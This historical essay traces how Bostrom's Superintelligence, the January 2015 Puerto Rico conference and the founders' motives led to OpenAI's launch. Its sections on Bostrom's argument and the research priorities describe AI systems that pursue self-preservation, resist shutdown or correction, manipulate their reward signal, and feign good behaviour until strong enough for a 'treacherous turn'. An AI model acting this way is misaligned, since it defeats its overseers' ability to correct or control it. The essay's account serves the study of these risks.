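# Superintelligence, the 2015 Puerto Rico conference and the founding of OpenAI

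## The people, the ideas and the question

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Its founders announced it on 11 December 2015. Two of them had already warned in public that machines more intelligent than people might end humanity. Elon Musk had called such machines "our greatest existential threat" (quoted in the *Superintelligence FAQ*), and Sam Altman had written in *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015) that they were probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Yet the mission Altman proposed to Musk in June 2015 was "to create the first general AI".

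In *Ego, fear and money*, Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) called this a "brain-stretching paradox". It is less paradoxical if you believe that somebody will build the machine regardless and that a lot depends on who builds it first. People have argued ever since about whether the founders really held those beliefs or found them convenient.

At its launch, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit research company, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It had nine technical founders, two co-chairs (Altman and Musk), no product, and $1 billion in promised donations, of which it expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. Today the business is a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission and consider interests beyond those of its shareholders. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it and held 26% of the equity when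 this arrangement took effect in October 2025 (OpenAI, *Our structure*). The company says it has more than a billion active users (AFP, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). Reuters reported that investors valued it at $1.25 trillion in November 2026 (*OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*, 2026).

### The people at the start of 2015

The warnings came mostly from outside the AI industry. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In the summer of 2014 he published *Superintelligence*, his book on the dangers of machines far more intelligent than humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher in California, had by then made related arguments online for more than a decade and had co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts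 Institute of Technology, helped found the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014, and it held its first large conference in 2015, in Puerto Rico.

Google had most of the AI talent. Larry Page, its co-founder and chief executive, was an old friend of Musk's and an optimist about AI. Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, ran DeepMind, the London laboratory he had co-founded in 2010 and Google had bought in 2014. Ilya Sutskever was a research scientist at Google. As a student in Toronto, he had helped build the image-recognition network that convinced much of the field in 2012 that neural networks worked.

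Musk ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and had been an early investor in DeepMind. Altman, then 29, ran Y Combinator (YC), which invests small sums in very young companies. Greg Brockman was chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, which he left later that year. None of the three was an AI researcher, so any laboratory they started would need researchers whom Google and Facebook also wanted to hire. One such researcher was Dario Amodei, who had trained as a physicist and was working on speech recognition at the Chinese company Baidu's laboratory in California. He later joined OpenAI and led work on its language models, then left to co-found a competitor, Anthropic.

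### The ideas, and how few people held them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine able to do the full range of intellectual work that humans do. The systems of 2015 were far narrower and needed separate training for each new task. A network that recognised dogs in photographs could not also translate French. The founders did not use consistent terms. The launch announcement used the term "human-level AI" instead of AGI, while Altman wrote in his essays about "superhuman machine intelligence" (SMI), which would surpass human ability.

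How long that further step would take matters a lot. An AI system that is good at AI research could help design a better one, which could design a better one still. People call this an intelligence explosion, or a hard takeoff if it happens very fast. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a blog post critical of OpenAI, asked readers to imagine a toy AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and enormously smarter by 1 February. The post argued that if progress is slow, there will probably be many AIs of similar ability, people will have time to adjust them, and the main worry will be who owns them. After a hard takeoff, it argued, it is unclear whether the owner would control the AI at all.

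This second worry is the control problem, which is how to ensure that a system more capable than its makers does what they intend. Even without malice, a system instructed to minimise deaths from cancer could, in principle, succeed by killing everyone, and if it were much cleverer than its operators, they might not see the plan in time to stop it. The result could be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The term excludes lesser disasters, even very bad ones. In his first essay, Altman allowed that an engineered virus was a more certain danger, but he ranked it below SMI because a virus would be unlikely to kill everyone.

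In 2014 it was embarrassing to say such things in a computer science department. "It's impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014", Altman told Bloomberg a decade later, adding that people had been afraid to talk to him. The interview is quoted in *Sam Altman says he 'stalked' his OpenAI cofounder* (Dyos, 2025). The remark flatters Altman, but documents from the time are consistent with it. In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, written in 2015, he complained that many people were almost proud of believing that silicon would never reproduce the algorithms in their neurons. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, put the annual budgets of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's institutes at about $1 million each in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). In January 2015 Musk gave FLI $10 million for research on AI risk, about five times the two institutes' combined annual budget.

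Talk of AGI was marginal, but Google paid $650 million for DeepMind, which had set out to build AGI from the start.

### From the book to the launch

Many of the dates below come from the founders' emails, which became public through Musk's lawsuit and two OpenAI blog posts. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the emails in one place.

- July 2014: Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appears in Britain.
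- August 2014: Musk recommends the book on Twitter.
- January 2015: FLI holds its conference in Puerto Rico, and Musk pledges the $10 million soon afterwards.
- February and March 2015: Altman publishes his two essays on machine intelligence.
- 25 May 2015: Altman asks Musk whether YC should start "a Manhattan Project for AI".
- 24 June 2015: Altman sends Musk a plan for a laboratory and its governing board, and Musk replies "Agree on all".
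- July 2015: Musk and Page quarrel about AI at Musk's birthday party.
- Summer 2015: Musk, Altman, Sutskever, Brockman and others discuss a new laboratory over dinner; Brockman puts this in August.
- 14 August 2015: DeepMind's ethics board holds its first meeting, at SpaceX.
- 20 November 2015: Altman proposes a Delaware non-profit called "YC AI", and Musk asks for something independent of YC.
- 22 November 2015: Brockman shares a draft announcement, and Musk urges a figure of $1 billion in place of $100 million.
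- 8 December 2015: Musk and Altman exchange versions of the opening paragraphs.
- 11 December 2015: The founders announce OpenAI, hours after Altman warns Musk that DeepMind is preparing large counteroffers to the staff.

OpenAI launched seventeen months after *Superintelligence* was published and less than seven months after Altman's first email. This timing fits the explanation that the warnings led to OpenAI, but it fits almost as well if both were responses to the sudden success of neural networks after 2012.

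### Five motives and two questions

Two of the five candidate motives are fears, and they are easy to confuse. One is the fear of an accident, in which someone builds a machine that nobody can control. By itself, this fear is a poor reason to start another laboratory, because that adds another place where the accident could happen and another competitor for the others to race. It becomes a reason only if the technology is coming anyway. Altman begins his email of 25 May with that premise, writing that stopping humanity from developing AI is almost certainly impossible.

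The other fear is of a rival's power. In this case the machine does what its owner wants, and the danger comes from the owner. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, given what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". This fear is a fairly direct reason to start a competing laboratory. It is also a reason to spread the technology widely, which someone worried mainly about accidents might think reckless.

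A person with scientific ambition can want to solve the hardest problem in computing whether or not it is dangerous. Brockman described looking for "a problem more important to me than my role within it". A desire for personal standing or control would show up in arguments over titles, board seats and votes. In his June plan, for instance, Altman named himself and Musk among five people who would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when the answer was not obvious.

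Money was another possible motive. OpenAI's non-profit form makes it implausible that the founders simply wanted to get rich in 2015, but they did consider financial rewards. In his first email, Altman suggested "startup-like compensation" if the project worked, and Brockman's November offer letters combined a $175,000 salary with a small stake in each new group of YC companies. Some of the researchers had a financial reason not to join. Wojciech Zaremba, one of the nine, had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI laboratory, according to a February 2016 email from Brockman.

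One person can have several of these motives at once, and their relative strength may differ from founder to founder. The question of what moved the founders therefore has to be asked of each one separately.

Whether OpenAI would have existed without the risk arguments is a separate question. Suppose that Musk and Altman acted from honest fear. A similar laboratory might still have appeared within a year or two, because neural networks had begun to work, companies were bidding millions for the people who understood them, and plenty of rich men would have liked a competitor to Google. Now suppose that neither of them believed a word of it. The arguments could still have been essential, by giving researchers a reason to turn down better-paid jobs. They may also have acted at one remove. Metz and colleagues report that it was Yudkowsky who introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, whose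 firm then became DeepMind's first major backer. If people worried about AI helped DeepMind into existence, they also helped to create the rival that OpenAI's founders feared. (Thiel appears again among the OpenAI donors whom Fortune (2015) listed on launch day.)

Emails help mainly with the first question. Answering the second requires a comparison with what other funders and laboratories were doing at the time, and any answer will be less certain.

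### How much weight each kind of record can bear

The private messages of 2015 are the best available evidence of motive. They are dated, and the people writing them did not yet know how events would turn out and were presumably not writing for a court. But in his early emails Altman was also trying to get Musk's money and name behind the project, so he had good reason to stress whatever Musk already worried about.

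The surviving selection is also slanted, since most of it comes from parties to *Musk v. Altman*, Musk's 2024 lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its non-profit form. Musk's side quoted a line about wanting a for-profit company from Brockman's private notes of 6 November 2017. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* included a longer extract from the same day in response. OpenAI has also published its own timeline, with emails it chose. Documents that neither side found useful may still be unpublished.

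The public statements of 2015, which come next, are good evidence of what the founders wanted others to believe, but weaker evidence of what they believed. Musk told Altman three days before the launch that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". He had asked for the $1 billion figure to avoid "sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, and promised to cover whatever others did not give. OpenAI (2024) said the non-profit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

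Even the wording of OpenAI's announcement needs checking against copies from the time. The version that Conn (2015) posted for FLI in *OpenAI Announced* says that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". OpenAI's own page, under the same date, now ends that sentence at "as possible". Anyone who read only the current page would think that the founders had stated this principle without a safety condition.

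Later testimony is the weakest evidence of motive, because memory fades and by then the speakers had fortunes and reputations at stake. Altman, for example, remembers telling people in 2014 that he wanted to start an AGI effort, and Dyos dates Altman's pursuit of Sutskever to the same year. But in May 2015 Altman was still asking Musk by email whether such a project would be a good idea. The discrepancy affects how to read Altman's essays of early 2015. They look like plain warnings if he had no laboratory in mind when he wrote them, but they might have been partly groundwork for one if he was already recruiting.

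Testimony under oath is better evidence than an interview because the other side can cross-examine the witness, and it may be the only evidence of conversations that nobody wrote down. But it did not lead to a finding on the founders' motives. The trial had seemed likely to depend on which billionaire the jurors believed, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. In May 2026, however, they decided only that Musk had sued too late, as Goldman reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

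## Bostrom's book and what Musk and Altman took from it

Musk and Altman both publicly recommended *Superintelligence* before they planned OpenAI. Bostrom spends most of the book arguing that the first machine far more intelligent than people could easily end humanity. He then makes a shorter and vaguer set of recommendations. Musk and Altman accepted much of the argument, but what they did in 2015 is harder to reconcile with the recommendations.

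Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, did not predict when such a machine would arrive. He thought it somewhat likely to happen this century, and he denied that his case depended on a breakthrough being close. He also warned that many of his points were probably wrong. (An endnote adds that he does not know which ones.)

### The argument

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He argues that nearly any level of intelligence in this sense could be combined with nearly any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. On this view, a superintelligence could lack the wisdom, including concern for others, that people tend to expect of a very intelligent machine. Its only aim could be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, or to calculate the digits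 of pi.

The thesis shows only that such a machine is possible. Bostrom separately argues that somebody might build one, because a goal like calculating pi is much easier to write in code than human flourishing or justice. A programmer in a hurry to get a system working would probably choose a goal of the easier kind.

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue them. He lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology, and acquiring resources. Even a machine that only calculates pi could therefore be dangerous. It can produce more digits with more computers, and it will produce none if someone switches it off. People are a possible threat to it, and their bodies consist of atoms that it could use for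 something else. Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as an agent among equally powerful rivals, which might have little to gain from expanding.

How dangerous this is depends on how much more powerful the machine is than everyone else, and so on how quickly it improves. Bostrom thinks that the takeoff could be slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) or fast (minutes, hours or days). He writes its speed as a fraction:

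Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. These quantities have no agreed units, so the formula is only qualitative, but it helps explain why Bostrom expects the pace of progress to change. At first, human engineers supply the effort. Later the system may contribute more to its own improvement than they do, a point Bostrom calls the crossover. Suppose the effort is then proportional to the system's intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks recalcitrance could well be low around human level, and he concludes that a takeoff, if one happens, will probably be explosive.

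If the takeoff is fast or moderate, Bostrom expects one project to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let it dominate the world. A six-month lead would be modest in a takeoff lasting decades, but a project with that lead would finish a week-long takeoff before its rivals began. The first superintelligence could therefore shape the whole future. It might well have a goal unrelated to human welfare, and it would probably have reasons to take resources that people need to survive. For these reasons, Bostrom calls existential catastrophe a "plausible default outcome" of creating superintelligence.

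Bostrom argues that developers cannot show a machine is safe by testing it in a closed environment and releasing it only if it behaves well. Good behaviour in confinement is useful to a machine whatever its goals are, because it leads to release. A hostile system might cooperate more and more convincingly until it was too strong to stop, and then act against its developers. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn, and it is the main reason he thinks developers must solve the control problem before they build such a system. They can fix a weak system after it fails, but they would get no second attempt after a failure on this scale.

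### A million paperclips

In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI that manages a factory has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth into paperclips, then begins converting the rest of the observable universe. Bostrom works through several versions of the obvious fix, which is to ask the AI for fewer paperclips.

Suppose an AI's goal is to make at least one million paperclips. After it has built a factory, made the paperclips and counted them, it still has a reason to continue, because a careful reasoner is never completely certain of a fact about the world. Its sensors or memory could be faulty. If it estimates a one in a billion chance that it fell short, stopping gives it a 0.999999999 chance of success, and making another thousand paperclips raises that chance very slightly. The goal gives no weight to the steel, the energy or the people living near the factory,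 so this tiny improvement is enough for the AI to make more, and it reaches the same result the next time it compares the two options.

Asking for exactly one million paperclips does not help. Extra paperclips would now spoil the result, so the AI recounts and inspects the existing ones and builds more computers to search for mistakes it may have missed. A target between 999,000 and 1,001,000 fails for the same reason, since the AI can never be sure it has hit the range. Bostrom's last attempt keeps the goal but has the AI stop searching as soon as it finds a plan with at least a 95% chance of success. The first plan it finds might be to maximise the probability of success, which easily passes the 95% test.

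In every version, the designer has left out nearly everything that people care about. Bostrom mentions that you could add a penalty for large effects on the world. Without claiming that the problem is unsolvable, he argues that it is much easier to convince yourself that you have found a solution than to find one, and that a superintelligence might see a loophole you missed.

### What Bostrom advised

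Despite these risks, Bostrom does not want the technology stopped, partly because superintelligence could remove other dangers, such as pandemics, asteroid impacts and the misuse of advanced nanotechnology. If both superintelligence and advanced nanotechnology are coming, he thinks it is better to get superintelligence first, because a safe one would protect people from dangerous nanotechnology. Nanotechnology would offer no such protection against a dangerous superintelligence, so developing it first would mean facing both risks in turn.

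This argument is about order, and Bostrom does not treat it as a reason to hurry. He expects the risk to fall a good deal over several decades as researchers learn more about control, and he calls this "a very strong consideration against extremely early arrival dates". He tentatively concludes that faster progress in computer hardware is undesirable. His general rule, differential technological development, is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. He acknowledges one consideration that could appeal to an impatient entrepreneur. If only the interests of people alive today count, the case for speed is much better, because nearly all of them will otherwise be dead within a century.

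Bostrom also wants rival developers to work together, because in his model of a race between teams, more competitors mean more danger. Small teams could pool their efforts, companies could merge or invest in one another, and states could eventually run a joint project. He pictures that project as "an extremely tightly controlled joint enterprise" rather than open science, and its scientists might have to live isolated from the rest of the world.

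For now he proposes a moral norm, the common good principle, under which people should develop superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity" and in line with widely shared ethical ideals. A company could adopt the principle through a windfall clause, a promise to share with everyone any profits above a very high threshold, such as a trillion dollars a year. The promise costs almost nothing to make, because hardly any company will ever reach the threshold.

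Bostrom's advice on what to do immediately is modest. He recommends more analysis of the strategic situation, a network of well-informed donors and researchers, and technical work on safety, with care to avoid work that mainly speeds AI up. In *A Difficult Topic*, from January 2015, Bostrom (2015) still thought the most useful step was to expand the "tiny but burgeoning" field of research on control. He wanted people talented in mathematics, theoretical computer science and maybe philosophy to work on it.

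A reader who wanted to found a laboratory could find some justification in the book, although Bostrom does not advise it. He grants that a small project run by an altruist could share its benefits fairly. He also describes, without endorsing it, an argument he finds in the writings of the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler. According to this argument, society will prepare seriously for a dangerous technology only once a large effort to build it is under way, so the effort should start early.

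*Superintelligence* opens with a fable about a flock of sparrows that sets out to find an owl's egg, hoping to raise a helpful owl, before any of them knows how to tame one. The two or three who stay behind to study taming find it extremely difficult without an owl to practise on. Bostrom dedicates the book to the sparrow who objected to the search, so he almost certainly sympathizes with that sparrow. But people who build AI in order to make it safe could also use the fable, by arguing that safety is hard to study without an AI to practise on.

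Bostrom is more explicit about the excuse that somebody else will build the technology anyway. He jokes about a researcher who expects a new device to destroy the world and adds, "Fortunately, we got the grant to build it!" He accepts, for the sake of argument, that every important technology will eventually be developed as long as research continues, but he still thinks it matters when it is developed, "by whom, and in what context".

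### Who read it, and what Musk already knew

In *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, Khatchadourian (2015) called the book "a dense meditation" and reported that it had nonetheless become a *New York Times* best-seller. Admirers compared it to *Silent Spring*, the 1962 book that turned many Americans against pesticides. Bill Gates recommended it. Speaking in China about people who saw no problem with AI, he asked, "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?"

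Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014, within weeks of its publication. "We need to be super careful with AI," he wrote. "Potentially more dangerous than nukes." In October he said that people developing AI were "summoning the demon". Bostrom discusses both the fear of a rival's power, which fits the nuclear comparison, and the fear of an accident, which fits the demon.

Musk's views came only partly from the book. In his acknowledgements, Bostrom thanks Musk for "extensive discussions" that helped to clarify his thinking, so the two men had talked before the book went to press. The same list includes Hassabis, Tegmark and Yudkowsky. Musk had also discussed the dangers of AI with Hassabis in 2012. When Musk recommended the book, he had probably known its arguments for some time.

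The arguments were not new to the world either. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015), in an essay also called *Superintelligence*, found nearly all the core ideas in Yudkowsky's writing and noted that Steve Omohundro had made the argument about instrumental goals in a 2008 paper. Bostrom's own notes include earlier examples. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about giving a badly specified purpose to a machine that people cannot interrupt, and by 1970 the statistician I. J. Good wanted an association to deal with the dangers of machine intelligence. Goertzel thought Bostrom's main contribution was his careful and sober treatment of themes that "would normally reek of SF". That probably mattered a lot to people like Gates, who were unlikely to spend years reading futurist mailing lists.

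There is less evidence of what Altman took from the book. He praised it in his first essay on machine intelligence, in February 2015, which is good evidence that he had read it by then. The essay does not show when he first came across the ideas or whether the book changed his mind.

### The critics

Most of the people who dismissed the book worked in AI. Khatchadourian found that many prominent researchers thought Bostrom's views implausible, or a distraction from nearer problems. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex". Another researcher said he did not worry about superintelligence for the same reason he did not worry about "overpopulation on Mars". At the time, AI systems could barely get a robot to open a door.

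In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a largely favourable review for the journal *Futures*, Brundage (2015) replied that the weakness of existing systems was irrelevant. He argued that if highly intelligent machines are hard enough to control, research on controlling them should begin even if they are decades away.

Brundage also reported objections by three other critics to particular steps in the argument. The economist Robin Hanson saw intelligence as a name for being good at many separate mental tasks, so "there's no one place to improve it" and no plausible way for one project to outpace the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace used research funding as a proxy for effort and found surprisingly little evidence that more effort produces much faster progress. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, suspected that AI research might run into exponentially growing complexity.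 In terms of Bostrom's fraction, recalcitrance would then rise faster than the system's ability, and the explosion would fizzle out.

Brundage accepted that the book hardly settled these questions, but he thought Bostrom had shown that an intelligence explosion was a serious enough possibility to study now. That seems right, and it justifies funding research on control, but it is a weaker reason to start a competitor to Google. If Hanson is right, it matters much less who is first, and the founders lose one of their main reasons for a new laboratory.

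Goertzel, who worked on an open-source AGI project called OpenCog, complained more generally that Bostrom kept treating possible outcomes as likely ones. He observed that the laws of physics allow your head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken, but nobody worries about that. An AI that people design and teach is not a random draw from all possible minds, so we can't infer much about the ones we will get from the fact that most possible minds would be indifferent to us.

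Bostrom has a partial answer in his point about hurried programmers, who would choose simple goals because they are easy to code. That works best against systems with an explicit goal that somebody has written down. Goertzel suggested that an AI might instead absorb human values by interacting with people, and the paperclip example applies less obviously to a system of that kind. (He admitted that it could still learn the wrong lessons.)

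Goertzel also proposed experiments on weaker AI systems to find out when treacherous turns happen. They could provide evidence for Bostrom's worry if weak systems deceived people. Good behaviour would be much less informative, since a treacherous system is supposed to behave well while it is weak. A clean result therefore could not reassure Goertzel much, and Bostrom's hypothesis is difficult to refute before it is too late. Goertzel thought the odds of AGI killing everyone were "not that high", but acknowledged that this was a subjective estimate. Bostrom's chapter on doom does not give a probability.

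Brundage was more critical of Bostrom's recommendations than of his argument. He found it hard to disagree with the rule about slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but Bostrom offered little guidance on which were which. Bostrom also did not explain how to get competing companies to invest in one another.

Brundage went further in comments for *Superintelligence 28* (2015), an online reading group's page on the book's discussion of collaboration. He argued that a highly secretive international project makes less sense if building AI takes long, hard work. He also doubted that making AI safer always makes it perform worse, because customers might reward careful companies. One participant replied that Bostrom was right to concentrate on cases where incentives do not already favour safety, because changing policy does the most good there.

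Another participant, a software developer, expected an international project to produce late and buggy software. The developer preferred a small, Silicon Valley-style team of excellent programmers in a single office, and had been toying with the idea that people worried about AI safety should start a company. The company would write safety-critical AI software, for drones for instance, so that a skilled team would be ready when it became possible to build a safe superintelligence. The group reached this part of the book in March 2015, two months before Altman first wrote to Musk about a laboratory. Nothing connects the comment to either man, but it is some evidence that a start-up was a fairly natural response to Bostrom's worries for people in the software business, even though Bostrom had not suggested one.

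### What the founders kept and what they dropped

Goertzel objected most strongly to what he saw as elitism. He read Bostrom as wanting a small, select group to develop AI under government protection, and he quoted the Ethiopian writer Hruy Tsegaye, who called this "the highway to tyranny". Goertzel preferred to develop AGI in the open, so that the whole world could contribute technical and moral insight. He conceded that people with bad aims could copy the code.

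On this point OpenAI's founders were closer to Goertzel than to Bostrom. Their promise to distribute AI broadly shares the aim of Bostrom's common good principle, but it differs greatly from his scenario of isolated scientists with a single vetted channel to the outside world.

The founders did keep Bostrom's warning of danger and the idea that it matters enormously who gets there first, which makes most sense if something like a decisive strategic advantage is real. In May 2015 Altman started from the view that nobody could stop AI, which was close to a premise Bostrom had been willing to accept. Bostrom's joke about the grant does not quite apply to Altman, because it targets someone who expects the same harm whatever he does. Altman could say that he meant to change the outcome, and Bostrom had agreed that it matters who develops a technology.

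Musk and Altman dropped Bostrom's preference for delay and for fewer competing teams, along with his view that the control problem should be solved before the machine is built. There is a reasonable defence of this. Bostrom himself observes that no benevolent, unified authority exists to carry out the best plan, and neither Musk nor Altman could slow DeepMind down. Who won the race might have looked like the only thing they could still influence.

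But they could also pay for research on control, as Bostrom advised, and Musk had already done so. Brundage reported that $1.5 million of Musk's gift to FLI was to go towards a centre led by Bostrom.

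## The Puerto Rico conference of January 2015

Bostrom had advised people worried about AI to build a network of well-informed donors and researchers. The Future of Life Institute did much of this in one weekend in January 2015, when it brought Bostrom, Musk, DeepMind's founders and several dozen academics to San Juan, Puerto Rico. The conference's visible results were an open letter, a list of research problems and a $10 million grant programme, none of which involved starting a laboratory. Yudkowsky, who was there, later said that OpenAI came out of the meeting. If it did, the conference contributed indirectly, through the people who met there or by changing how others saw the subject.

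### Three days in San Juan

The conference, called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", ran from the evening of 2 January to lunch on 5 January. FLI organised it with Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). According to CRASSH, a humanities research centre at Cambridge, Jaan Tallinn funded it. Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, had co-founded both FLI and CSER.

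The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives the full programme. The organisers admitted no journalists and applied the Chatham House rule, promising not to share anyone's statements without permission. This presumably made people more candid, but it means the programme is better evidence of who spoke than of what they said.

DeepMind helped to run the event. Its three founders, Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, sat on the eleven-member scientific organising committee, as did Peter Norvig, Google's director of research. Google owned DeepMind, so more than a third of the committee came from the company that OpenAI's founders later set out to rival.

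The conference had five three-hour sessions. Saturday opened with an overview talk on each of four themes: economics, law, how and when people might create human-level AI, and the long-term future. Each theme then had its own session, usually a few twenty-minute talks followed by a panel. The early afternoons were free for "breakout sessions on the beach". If anyone discussed a new laboratory that weekend, it seems more likely that they did so during this free time than in the formal sessions.

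On Sunday morning Hassabis and two other speakers discussed how and when human-level AI might arrive. The organisers had asked participants to save questions about machines' goals, and about what would happen afterwards, for a four o'clock session titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Its agenda included likely outcomes, ways of containing a powerful system, and what people could do now to make a good outcome more likely.

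The four speakers were Bostrom, the computer scientist Bart Selman, Tallinn and Musk. Selman had co-chaired a 2008–09 panel on the long-term future of AI for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American society. A subgroup of that panel had reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion. Legg and Yudkowsky joined the discussion afterwards, along with the roboticist Murray Shanahan and the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had predicted in 1993 that superhuman AI would end the human era. Robin Hanson, who doubted that one project could outpace the world, also attended the conference, but the organisers had put him on the economics panel. FLI posted slides from Bostrom, Selman and Tallinn but none from Musk.

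The argument of *Superintelligence* was prominent at the conference, but only about a fifth of the scheduled sessions dealt with it. Much of the rest covered topics like jobs, driverless cars and legal liability.

### Who was there

The Future of Life Institute's participant list, *The Future of AI* (2015), has short biographies of 77 people, including Musk, Sutskever and DeepMind's three founders. At least eleven of the 77 worked for Google or DeepMind, including Google's general counsel and a senior manager from its public policy team. Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's institutes each sent several people.

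Altman, Brockman and Amodei most likely did not attend, since neither the list nor the caption to the group photograph names them. The list is incomplete. The caption names seven people who are missing from it, including the writer Sam Harris and JB Straubel, Tesla's chief technology officer. But if Altman, Brockman and Amodei had been there, FLI would have had to leave each of them out of both records. Of OpenAI's two co-chairs and nine technical founders, only Musk and Sutskever appear in either one.

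Altman's absence matters most because he proposed a laboratory to Musk that May. He could have learned about the conference from Musk, the newspapers or the published letter, but neither he nor Brockman, who was still at Stripe, can have picked up the idea by attending.

Amodei did have a connection to the conference within a few months, through Howie Lempel, who attended it and advised a large donor on global catastrophic risks. That spring, Lempel reviewed applications for Musk's grants with Amodei's help. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes Amodei as a technical adviser. By the middle of 2015, then, Amodei had read a good number of proposals for making AI safe, although nothing suggests that this led him to OpenAI.

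### A letter that almost anyone could sign

FLI announced the open letter on 11 January, according to Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015). The full text is in FLI's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The letter begins with the successes of AI research, such as speech recognition and machine translation, and suggests that AI might one day help to end disease and poverty. Researchers had mostly worked on making AI more capable, and the signatories recommended more work on making it "robust and beneficial" as well. They summarized the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

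The letter is hard to disagree with. It does not mention extinction, superintelligence or an intelligence explosion, and it does not contain the words "risk", "danger" or "safety". The closest it comes to a warning is the phrase "potential pitfalls".

Some signatories had been much blunter in public than FLI's letter was. In a 2014 newspaper article, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek compared humanity's preparations for AI to leaving the lights on for an alien civilisation due in a few decades. They argued that AI's long-term effect depends on "whether it can be controlled at all". The University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015), which quotes the article, notes that all four also signed the letter, which it calls "rather modest".

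The letter's modesty probably explains the range of people who signed it. They included Musk, Hawking, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Sutskever and DeepMind's founders, as well as the three best-known pioneers of neural networks, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. Ben Goertzel, who thought Bostrom's case was overstated, also signed, as did Oren Etzioni, who had spoken of a "Frankenstein complex". Signing didn't contradict Etzioni's earlier statements, because he had never objected to making AI work as intended.

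More than 8,000 people eventually signed the letter. The AAAI's *AI Magazine* printed it as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), with a note that nearly 7,000 people had signed by press time. The signatures are good evidence that AI researchers were willing to endorse work on reliability, but very weak evidence that they feared a catastrophe, since nobody had asked them about one.

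### The research priorities

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), a longer document that accompanied the letter, discussed Bostrom's concerns much more openly than the letter did. It set out problems for researchers to work on, using suggestions from people at the conference. Russell was the co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Daniel Dewey worked at Bostrom's institute.

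"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" began with near-term questions about unemployment, privacy, autonomous weapons and who should pay when a driverless car crashes. It then divided the technical work into four problems and discussed each for both the systems of the time and systems that might surpass people at most mental tasks.

| Problem | Near-term version | Long-term version |
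|---|---|---|
| Verification: did we build the system right? | Proving that a self-driving car's software meets its specification | Proving that a system stays safe after it has rewritten itself many times |
| Validity: did we build the right system? | A robot vacuum cleaner that finds a loophole in its instructions | A very capable system that manipulates its own reward signal |
| Security: can someone manipulate it? | Attackers who exploit bugs | A system that might itself be the attacker, and needs a secure container |
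| Control: can we fix it once it is running? | Handing a car back to a human driver | A system that resists shutdown or a change of purpose |

Verifying that an AI system meets its requirements isn't enough to ensure that it behaves well. A proof about an AI system typically has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Even if the proof is correct, the system can misbehave because φ is false in the real world or because ψ is the wrong requirement. Suppose ψ requires a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible, and the robot can empty its own container. It can then dump the dirt on the floor, clean it up and repeat this forever. The designer should have required a clean floor instead. Bostrom's paperclip factory involves the same kind of mistake, but it is hypothetical, whereas robot vacuum cleaners are already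 on sale.

The long-term problems restate much of *Superintelligence* in more technical language, and Russell and colleagues cite the book half a dozen times. Two of Bostrom's instrumental goals, staying in existence and acquiring resources, appear among the problems of control. Russell and colleagues wanted research on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist correction, and on systems that infer what people want by watching what they do. They also described an obstacle to verifying a machine that improves itself. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a powerful formal system cannot, in the obvious way, prove that a similar system is reliable without itself becoming inconsistent.

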